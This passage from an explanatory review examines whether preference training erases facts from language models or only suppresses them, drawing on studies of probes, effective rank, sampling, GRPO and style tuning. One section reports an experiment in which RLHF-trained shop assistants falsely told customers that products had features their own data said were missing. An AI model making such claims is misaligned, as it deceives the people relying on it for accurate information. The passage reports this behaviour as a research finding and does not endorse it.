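OLMo 2, an earlier family of models from the makers of Olmo 3, also has public checkpoints for each stage. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested the seven-billion-parameter version on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. The table shows how many times it failed in 400 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 attempts |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
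| After DPO | 49 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 48 |

The accuracy of a probe for the same information rose from 78.7 to 95.3 percent at SFT and then levelled off. DPO changed little in either measure. Many of the differences that Du and colleagues and Minder and colleagues report could also come almost entirely from SFT.

In a version of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning on code, accuracy on this kind of recall fell from 59 to 51 percent over 2,400 steps, while a newly fitted probe showed no trend. The model evidently got worse at using information that its activations still held, although a flat trend doesn't prove that none of it was lost. Both results concern information in the prompt, which a model can handle well even if its weights have lost facts.

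### Effective rank

Another way to look for lost capacity is to measure how many directions a layer actually uses. Researchers record activations for many texts, find the principal directions of variation, and calculate the share pᵢ of the total variance along each. The effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal shares of the variance, and about 1.2 when one direction has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each.

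Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* that effective rank falls as developers add stages of tuning. It fell from 0.74 of the layer's dimensions in the base model to 0.71 after general SFT, 0.66 after mathematics, 0.63 after code and 0.58 after safety training. The model also became harder to teach. After the same small amount of training on a new task, the base model scored 71.0 and the last checkpoint scored 60.7.

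Every stage in that sequence was SFT, so the figures do not show that preference training fills up a network. The researchers worked mostly with LoRA and models of one to two billion parameters, and they report the figures without error ranges or the name of the model. They state that preference optimization makes activations line up more closely with a few common directions, but they give no numbers for this in the main text.

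*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect for the preference stage. In Tülu 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, SFT and DPO both spread the activations over more directions, and only the later reinforcement learning on checkable tasks narrowed them. The two studies used different models, texts and token positions, any of which might explain the disagreement, but together they show that preference training doesn't consistently narrow the activations.

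Even a clear fall in effective rank wouldn't show that a model had lost facts. Li, Agrawal and colleagues also followed Pythia models through pre-training, and accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during a phase in which the activations were concentrating on fewer directions. When they removed the ten strongest directions from the activations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 percent. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 15.5 percent. The information needed for the answers lay in the many weak directions, and effective rank doesn't show which of those still carry facts and which carry noise.

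## Facts a tuned model holds but does not state

Several recent studies take questions that a tuned model answers wrongly and look for signs that it holds the right answer anyway. They find many cases where it does. But most of these studies tested only tuned models, so they don't show whether preference training hid the facts.

### Ranking answers from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair every correct answer *a* with every plausible wrong answer *b*. Under a scoring method *S*, the model's knowledge is

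K = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (all pairs).

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score.

One of the study's questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B scored six answers.

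| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

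Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four, yet its activations contain enough information to rank both correct answers first.

The full test covered the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Its roughly 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a work's author. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them. If the right answer never came up, the researchers added it to the list. A linear probe produced the internal score from the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions that the model normally got right, and paired each right answer with a wrong one from the same model. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the subject at all, rather than which answer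 was correct.

The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent and ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of questions, the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

The best external score always came from prompting the model to judge whether a given answer was correct. Anyone who suggests the answer first can therefore get the model to confirm some facts that it hardly ever generates.

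The gap probably overstates how much a model could be made to produce. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores used no training questions, so the probe may have learned what correct answers to such questions tend to look like. Recognizing an answer is also easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. It reached 32.0 percent when they made sure the right answer was among the choices.

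Hidden knowledge could also result from either output reweighting or a readout failure. The researchers used whichever layer gave the best probe, and information in a middle layer may never reach the output. They tested no base models, since users mostly deal with tuned ones, and a base model might hide just as much. The comparison should be feasible because base and tuned models share nearly the same direction for truth.

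### Facts that return in their original context

Private models don't allow probes, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used prompts to test 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In their terms, a model encodes a fact if, after reading the article up to where the fact appears, it can either complete the sentence or answer a question inserted there. It knows the fact if it can answer four questions without the article, two that ask about the fact in the article's order and two that ask in reverse. The model attempted each test eight times and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

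GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the models that encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly. When the models could reason before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each test would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99 percent of the time, but all four knowledge tests only 66 percent of the time. Real results for the same fact are correlated, which makes the effect smaller, but some gap would appear even if context made no difference.

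The effect of reasoning is better evidence that the models had stored the facts. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20 percent of those they did not encode. The questions needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve what they had stored.

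Their encoding figures also limit how much tuning can have erased. After all of its developer's training, Gemini 3 Pro still encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5 percent from the most-visited fifth. Even if tuning caused every failure, it removed at most about 5.5 percent of the rarer facts. This limit assumes the article didn't give the answer away, although the researchers did try to exclude facts that a reader could guess. It also applies only to Wikipedia, which developers probably favour in their training data, and Tarnholt may not have a page. The limit is much looser for small models. Gemma 3 27B failed to encode 23 percent of the facts and the one-billion-parameter version 85 percent, and the data don't show which of these facts the models lost and which they never learned.

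An earlier theory suggests why the form of a prompt matters so much. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan treat a model as first inferring from the prompt which task it faces. Fine-tuning makes it more likely to infer one of the tasks in the tuning data, so an ability can drop out of use while remaining intact. A simple way to write this is

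P(answer | prompt) = Σ_t P(t | prompt) · P(answer | t, prompt),

where the sum runs over possible tasks *t*.

Suppose that when the model treats a question about Tarnholt as a request for a fact, it gives the right date, 1843, 70 percent of the time. When it treats the question as a request for a pleasant description, it gives that date 10 percent of the time. If it treats the question as a request for a fact 80 percent of the time, it gives the right date 58 percent of the time overall. If tuning reduces that 80 percent to 20, the overall rate falls to 22 percent, although the model would handle each kind of request exactly as before.

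Changing the prompt so that it looks less like the tuning data can test the theory. If the model has only switched tasks, the ability should return without further training. Palit and colleagues cite this work as finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Placing a question inside its original article is a similar test, but showing what preference training changed would require running it on the same model before and after that training. A failed test would be weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt might still work.

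### Training a model to state what it holds

If a tuned model gives the right answer too little probability, rewarding correct answers should make it give that answer more often. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by training three instruction-tuned models with GRPO. The models answered simple factual questions with no source text and no written reasoning. A larger language model graded each answer, giving a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, including reworded versions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during this training.

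The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SFT and DPO were trained on the same sets of questions for comparison.

| Model | Test | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 63.54 | 62.35 | 64.40 | 69.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.15 | 29.45 | 30.48 | 46.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 23.52 | 29.52 | 24.49 | 31.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleQA | 5.43 | 5.43 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
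| OLMo 2 7B | TriviaQA | 54.86 | 57.67 | 55.62 | 65.85 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Natural Questions | 22.79 | 25.39 | 23.06 | 36.91 |
| OLMo 2 7B | PopQA | 21.07 | 25.74 | 21.28 | 27.48 |
| OLMo 2 7B | SimpleQA | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.88 | 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 49.39 | 51.79 | 52.43 | 59.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Natural Questions | 21.42 | 23.67 | 22.94 | 34.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PopQA | 16.96 | 22.07 | 17.82 | 22.27 |
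| Qwen2.5 7B | SimpleQA | 4.15 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 3.88 |

GRPO raised accuracy by a relative 27 percent on average over all twelve rows, or about 36 percent without SimpleQA. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.64 to 49.61 percent. Outside SimpleQA, DPO gained only about one percentage point on average, compared with ten for GRPO, so it did little to help models state facts they held, but it did not make them worse at it.

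PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, did about as well as GRPO on Natural Questions, so reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce a model's factual recall. The effect depends on which outputs receive high reward.

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Among questions the model normally got wrong, GRPO fixed about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, about 84 percent of those with 65 or more, and 6 to 13 percent of those with none. After training, one or two attempts were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 attempts had been before. With 256 attempts, the original model did nearly as well as the trained one, so it could usually reach the same answers. Training had moved probability toward those answers, as output reweighting in reverse would do.

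A correct answer among 256 samples is weak evidence of knowledge on its own. A model that guesses right 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. But luck can't explain why training on some facts made the model favour the right answers to questions about other facts. Part of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the test requires, but SFT could have taught that too, and SFT lowered Llama's score on Natural Questions.

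The most useful training questions were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone gave about 83 percent of the full gain. Over many more attempts, the model occasionally produced a correct answer, and the reward then made that answer more likely. The training may have failed on SimpleQA because such successes were too rare. The models may also lack many of the facts SimpleQA tests, since gains that carried over between the other tests did not reliably extend to it.

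Developers had already tuned all three models before the experiment began, so the results show that tuned models hold facts they fail to state, but not that preference training suppressed those facts. A base model learns to continue web text, where a common mistake can appear more often than the right answer, so the right answer may have had a low probability from the start. Researchers could test for suppression directly with OLMo 2's public checkpoints by comparing accuracy on one attempt with accuracy on 256 attempts in the base model, after SFT, and after DPO. If the gap widened at DPO while accuracy on 256 attempts held steady, that would point to suppression by preference training.

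### Finding a route to the answer

A fact can also be hard to reach because the model tries to recall it in one step. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary tuned models with related models trained to reason. When asked what the medical code 57.95 stands for, the ordinary model guessed a description, while the reasoning model recalled the chapter of the code book, then the range of codes, and arrived at the replacement of a urinary catheter.

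Prompting ordinary models to work through the hierarchy in the same way removed much of the difference. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 54.1 to 71.7 percent correct, and its gap to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 23.7 to 7.5 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 received no training between the two prompts, so it must already have held much of the information.

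These pairs of models differ in more than reinforcement learning, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-8B. They trained it on facts it got wrong and whose two parts never appeared together in a large text collection. They then tested it on facts that appear often in such text but that the model had missed in three attempts. The two sets involved different kinds of relation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0 to 10.1 percent, while SFT raised it to 0.96 percent. A model will get a few such questions right by luck on a fourth attempt, but the SFT result suggests this effect was small. Most of the gain came from training on fresh answers from the current model. Repeatedly sampling answers and training the model to imitate the correct ones, with no penalty for wrong ones, raised accuracy to 9.62 percent.

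The paper's evidence from the model's activations is weaker. The researchers compared activations in the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B for 100 medical codes, once for a question about the code and once for a statement that gave its meaning. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. They conclude that tuning mostly changes how the model processes questions and leaves its factual representations intact. But the difference is small, and the statements already contain the answer, so a model that had forgotten what code 57.95 means could still represent a statement about it normally.

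### When claims come apart from the evidence

Research on RLHF itself offers a clearer before-and-after comparison, although with facts that the model reads in its prompt. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In its imaginary online shop, an assistant could see details of three products, while the customer saw only the prices and asked about a particular feature. The details showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this open. The RLHF training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

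The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| What the product details said | Llama 3 8B before RLHF (%) | Llama 3 8B after RLHF (%) | Llama 2 7B before RLHF (%) | Llama 2 7B after RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

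The researchers measured belief and assertion separately. For assertion, another language model read the assistant's reply and classified what it had claimed. For belief, they asked the assistant directly whether the product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and recorded the probability *p* of the first token of its answer. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] · √(q(1 − q)).

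Here *r* is the correlation between belief and claim, μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and *q* is the share of positive claims. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly or always contradict them, and 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues report that the models' claims became detached from the truth much more than their beliefs did.

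This measure of belief may be unreliable for several reasons. The probability *p* is an output of the tuned model, so RLHF could have changed it along with the sales talk. A probe on the activations would be more independent. The question also doesn't let the model answer "the details don't say", even though this was the correct answer in a third of the controlled scenarios. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

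The index can also rise without the assistant becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose its beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5. The correlation between belief and claim is then 0.87, and the index is 0.13. If RLHF lowers the threshold to 0.1, the assistant claims features much more often and the index rises to 0.48, although belief still determines every claim.

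The false claims themselves don't depend on the index. After RLHF, Llama 3 8B contradicted the product details in its prompt about two times in three. Someone who saw only its sales talk might have concluded that it could no longer read a product description. Preference training can therefore produce many more false statements while the correct information remains available, and the same tendency could explain part of the fall in TruthfulQA scores. But a fact in a prompt isn't stored in the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF affects stored facts, such as Tarnholt's date, in the same way.

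### Facts that no test recovers

Light retraining can reveal stored facts that prompts and sampling miss. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a small model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

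At each stage, the researchers took a copy of the model, retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 percent in the copy taken after those first 150 steps, and to 96 percent in the copy taken at the end of the training on new people. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. The true loss was about 4 percent, though on an ordinary test the model would have seemed to have lost most of its facts.

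More training on the new material does not always bring old facts back. Besides invented people, Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on real products whose manufacturers it had not learned. Its recall of old facts kept falling even after it had learned all the new ones, but removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, as it had with the invented people. The researchers attribute the lasting loss to a shift that continued to help with the new facts, because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer's type. The same could happen in preference training if a general shift toward friendly, detailed answers keeps earning reward. Nothing in the training would then reverse the shift, and it would continue to hide facts the model still holds.

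Neither study used preference training, but their methods, along with sampling and probes, could help test whether a model still holds a fact it has stopped stating. Researchers would select facts that the model states reliably under several wordings of the question just before preference training but no longer states afterwards. If training has only reweighted the model's answers, at least one of these methods should recover those facts.

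Sampling, like probing, needs a chance baseline. If 200 founding years are equally plausible for Tarnholt, a model that knows nothing about the town will still give the correct year, 1843, about five times in 1,000 samples, so a single correct answer among them is not evidence that the model knows the year.

If sampling, probing and light retraining all failed to recover certain facts, that would be evidence against output reweighting and most forms of readout failure. It would not yet show that capacity had been reallocated, because random drift in the weights can also erase facts. Each method also misses some facts that are present, so we would expect a few unrecovered facts in any model. The first evidence for the capacity claim would be clearly more unrecovered facts after preference training than after equally long training on neutral data.

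## How much of the change is style

If preference training mostly changed how a model words its answers, it would be unlikely to displace facts. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

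"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 example answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the comparison was with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

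LIMA is now mainly of historical interest. It had no preference training, and the preference-trained models in the comparison started from different base models, so the results can't isolate the effect of preference training. People's preferences also depend partly on style, which makes them a poor test of whether tuning changes anything else.

The hypothesis combines three claims that need separate evidence:

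- Tuning adds little knowledge.
- Tuning removes little knowledge.
- Tuning changes only style.

If tuning changes only style, the other two claims, that it adds little knowledge and that it removes little, are also true. But they can be true even if tuning changes more than style. For example, a model may learn to agree with its users without gaining or losing any facts. Adding little knowledge doesn't guarantee removing little, as Altaf's experiment with random noise showed. Only the claim that tuning removes little directly contradicts the capacity explanation.

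### Whether tuning adds knowledge

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. They then had GPT-4o classify the errors that Llama 3 made on mathematics problems and on questions that take two steps to answer. Formatting errors fell over the first 100 examples and then levelled off. Reasoning errors kept falling with more examples, up to the full 7,500 for mathematics.

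They also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and others on 1,000 examples of each task. GPT-4o judged which answers were better, with ties allowed.

| Test | Correct after LIMA examples (%) | Correct after task examples (%) | Judge preferred LIMA-trained model (%) | Judge preferred task-trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 0.24 |
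| Two-step questions (SubQA) | 21 | 36 | 20 | 57 |

In mathematics, the judge nearly always preferred the model that got far fewer problems right. A preference test like the one in *LIMA* can therefore miss large differences in ability.

Better reasoning scores don't show that a model has gained knowledge, since it may only have become better at using what it had. A third experiment tested for new knowledge with 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. The researchers first trained the model on two-step questions about older subjects, which raised its accuracy on simple questions about the new events from 8 to 32 percent. The training contained nothing about those events, so the model must have been guessing better or using scraps of relevant knowledge.

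Raghavendra and colleagues then trained the model on the events themselves, and accuracy reached 81 percent on the simple questions and 55 percent on questions that needed a further step. The simple questions were part of the training data, so the 81 percent mostly reflects memorization. Still, fine-tuning can clearly teach a model new facts when the data contain them. The study used only SFT, however, and preference data are rarely designed to teach facts.

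### Measuring superficiality by program length

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it by how much information someone must add to a model to get a given score. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity as

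C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ },

which is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches the score with access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter, and all of these count toward its length. On this definition, the hypothesis is that a short program is enough for many tasks that would need a very long one without the model.

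The results support this. Before adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, and one of about 1.2 million bits raised it to 78.4 percent. Much longer programs barely improved on that. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. The best instruction-following scores required slightly more than 10 million bits.

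At 2 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model can store 64 billion bits, so 1.2 million bits is about 0.002 percent of its capacity. This is similar to the earlier estimate from preference labels, although the two calculations have little in common.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after all their post-training. The pre-trained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score for following instructions. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The researchers conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

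Post-training did more than change style. The best GSM8K score that Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get from SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, rose from 58.4 percent before post-training to 82.8 percent afterwards. They point out that post-training had included the training data for both tests, so the weights already contained some of the information the researchers would otherwise have had to supply.

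All these lengths are upper limits, because no general algorithm can find the shortest program. Some may be far too high. Reaching SmolLM3's best score before post-training took a program of 50 billion bits, about the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. The GSM8K training data take up only about 30 million bits, so a much shorter program may exist.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues address the objection from Raghavendra and colleagues by including a target score in their definition of superficiality. Reaching the highest score may take a lot of data even when a respectable score takes very little. But the definition has no threshold for how short the program or how high the score must be, so superficiality under it is a matter of degree.

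None of their tasks tests factual recall without a source, but the same measure, program length, could detect lost facts. Suppose a model knows the founding dates of 10,000 obscure towns, each with 200 plausible years. If preference training only makes the model less likely to state the dates, a short prompt might recover them. If it erases them, the program has to supply about 7.6 bits per town, or 76,000 bits in total. Comparing program lengths just before and just after preference training would put a rough upper limit on the loss.

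*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes another way to measure what training adds. Researchers record how many bits the model needs to encode each training label just before it learns from that label. They add up these counts and subtract the bits the finished model would need for the same labels. The difference is the predictive information the model has absorbed, which may help distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one.

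The type of training alone isn't enough to tell which of these has happened. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT on good demonstrations can teach a model things it could not have produced, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting model may only amplify what it already does. The outcome also depends on the starting model. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that models could master every step of a task and still fail to learn the whole task through reinforcement learning, because they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest amount of supervised training on complete solutions, they could learn the rest through reinforcement learning.

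When a model samples good answers, the update can be tiny. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) proposes adapters for reinforcement learning with as few as one trained parameter, and an adapter that small can store almost no new facts.

### How much a change to the output can reproduce

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares the next token that base and tuned models favour at each position in an answer. The models agree at most positions. They differ mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and the differences matter most near the start of the answer.

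This count weights every token equally, so it is a weak test for changes in facts. In a 100-token answer about Tarnholt, the founding date might take up two tokens. If tuning changed 1843 to 1871 and nothing else, the models would still agree on 98 percent of the tokens.

In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), starting a base model's response with a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", was enough to narrow its outputs to the range typical of tuned models. The loss of variety that Liu measured may therefore require only a small change to the model, though the size of the loss again depended on the training recipe.

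Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much of tuning they could reproduce by changing only a base model's last step. They kept all the transformer layers of LLaMA 2 fixed and adjusted only the output layer, which turns the final activations *h* into scores for the next token:

scores = (W + ΔW)h.

They trained the adjustment ΔW to match the output probabilities of LLaMA 2's chat version. Like the chat model, the modified base model gave no unsafe or toxic answers on their tests. It also achieved much of the chat model's improvement over the base model in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, where answers had to be both true and informative.

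| Model | Test | Base (%) | Base with adjusted output layer (%) | Chat model (%) | Share of the gain reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | GSM8K | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | GSM8K | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | TruthfulQA | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | TruthfulQA | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67 |

Chen and colleagues estimate that the adjusted layer accounts for 58 percent of the overall gain on GSM8K and 78 percent on TruthfulQA. This layer can use only what is in the base model's final activations, so most of the gain in truthfulness didn't depend on better retrieval of facts in earlier layers. The adjustment is more flexible than the single-direction shift that DPO sometimes resembles, but it acts at the same late point in the model.

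The researchers attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context. In one problem about the cost of pastries, the modified model copied the chat model's step-by-step style and worked out the three subtotals correctly ($204, $160 and $330), but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. The chat model's earlier layers may just use the same knowledge more reliably, so this gap doesn't show that tuning added knowledge.

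A change confined to the last layer can still be large. The output layer of LLaMA 2 7B has about 131 million weights, far more than many LoRA adapters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that on Olmo 3 7B, the output-layer method needed longer programs and scored lower than other methods. The LLaMA 2 chat models were also trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the shares in the table don't apply to preference training alone.

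### What preference training rewards

Answer length is one of the simplest things preference training can change. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. They traced the bias toward long answers mainly to reward models, which learn it from the preference data.

Other preferences go beyond style. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyze seven preference datasets and found that a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of the preferences. Some of these features concerned tone, such as Reddit users' liking for jokes, while others concerned content, such as a tendency among users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, to vote against refusals. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human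 preferences*, attributes much of the signal to five to ten concepts per dataset. A preference dataset may therefore teach a model only a few things.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, measured which features preference training relies on. They froze two versions of Gemma 2 and trained an adapter on preference pairs, using the SimPO loss, to strengthen or weaken features from a sparse autoencoder at one layer. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into style (such as punctuation, lists and formatting), alignment (such as ethics, safety and honesty) and everything else.

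After training, the researchers switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured how much the preference loss rose. They also trained new adapters that could not use style features.

| Condition | Preference loss, Gemma 2 2B | Preference loss, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the trained adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
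| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both groups switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter trained without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

Switching off the style features undid about 58 percent of the improvement in the smaller model and 21 percent in the larger one. Switching off the alignment features undid 1 and 6 percent, respectively. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the adapters used presentation as a stand-in for quality.

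Style's contribution is less clear in the larger, 9B model, where most of the improvement survived without the style features. An adapter that never had access to them achieved about 96 percent of the original improvement, so style was evidently an easy way to satisfy the preferences but hardly a necessary one. Switching off both groups of features reduced the improvement by more than their separate effects combined, so the shares can't simply be added. Even then, 35 percent of the improvement remained in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger one. This remainder must have come from features in neither group, some of which could concern facts.

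These adapters are also an imperfect model of ordinary preference training. Both Gemma models had already been instruction-tuned, the adapters acted on only one layer, and the language model's sorting agreed only moderately well with human labels. Answer quality collapsed too, with the larger model's win rate against a reference model falling from 34.71 to 0.20 percent.

### When training on style changes more than style

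Training aimed only at style can change the content of a model's answers. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3.8-27B on 519 Korean answers rewritten as short, plain prose. The share of the model's answers with bullet points fell from 97.3 to 0.6 percent, and their median length from at least 1,329 characters to 152. Han then measured two behaviours that the training had not targeted.

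One measure was whether the model answered questions it should have left open. The test had 8,139 questions about social groups. The text didn't give enough information to answer them, so the correct response was "unknown". The original model named someone anyway 18.59 percent of the time. Across three training runs, this rate rose by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Han also did three control runs using the same prompts with the original long answers, and in those the rate fell by an average of 1.53 points.

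The difference of 2.34 points between the two sets of runs was statistically clear, although two of the three style runs were not clearly different from the original model. Han could not identify which aspect of style was responsible. Truncating the long answers gave results between those of the other two sets, and short answers that kept their hedges gave changes from −2.52 to +1.71 points.

When the text contained the answer, accuracy was 88.20 percent before style training and 89.82 percent after. The model could still understand the questions, so the training had mainly changed how readily it answered.

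The other behaviour was whether the model volunteered required warnings when discussing investments, such as that investors may lose their principal. Han used two programs to detect these warnings in the cases that called for them. After style training, the share with a warning fell from 27.6 to 6.1 percent according to the stricter program and from 36.4 to 14.0 percent according to the looser one, a drop of about 22 points on both.

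Han tested whether shorter answers could explain this by asking both models for answers of a fixed length. At 400 and 800 characters, the style-trained model gave warnings only 3 to 5 points less often than the original. At 100 and 200 characters, there was no clear difference. Even 100 characters left room for warnings, since a version trained further to include them gave them about 60 points more often than the original at that length.

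Asking the original model for shorter answers could therefore reproduce most of the apparent loss. A model trained to be brief might likewise leave the founding date out of its description of the town of Tarnholt, and a test that searched descriptions for dates would count the date as forgotten.

Han cautions that although shorter length is enough to produce most of the drop in warnings, the experiment doesn't prove that it caused the drop after style training. The two detectors also agreed much better on some models' answers than on others'. More seriously, the software that collected the investment answers recorded which model it was supposed to contact but didn't check which one replied, so Han reports the disclosure results as unverified on this point. The test of unanswerable questions did include that check.

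### Whether tuning removes knowledge

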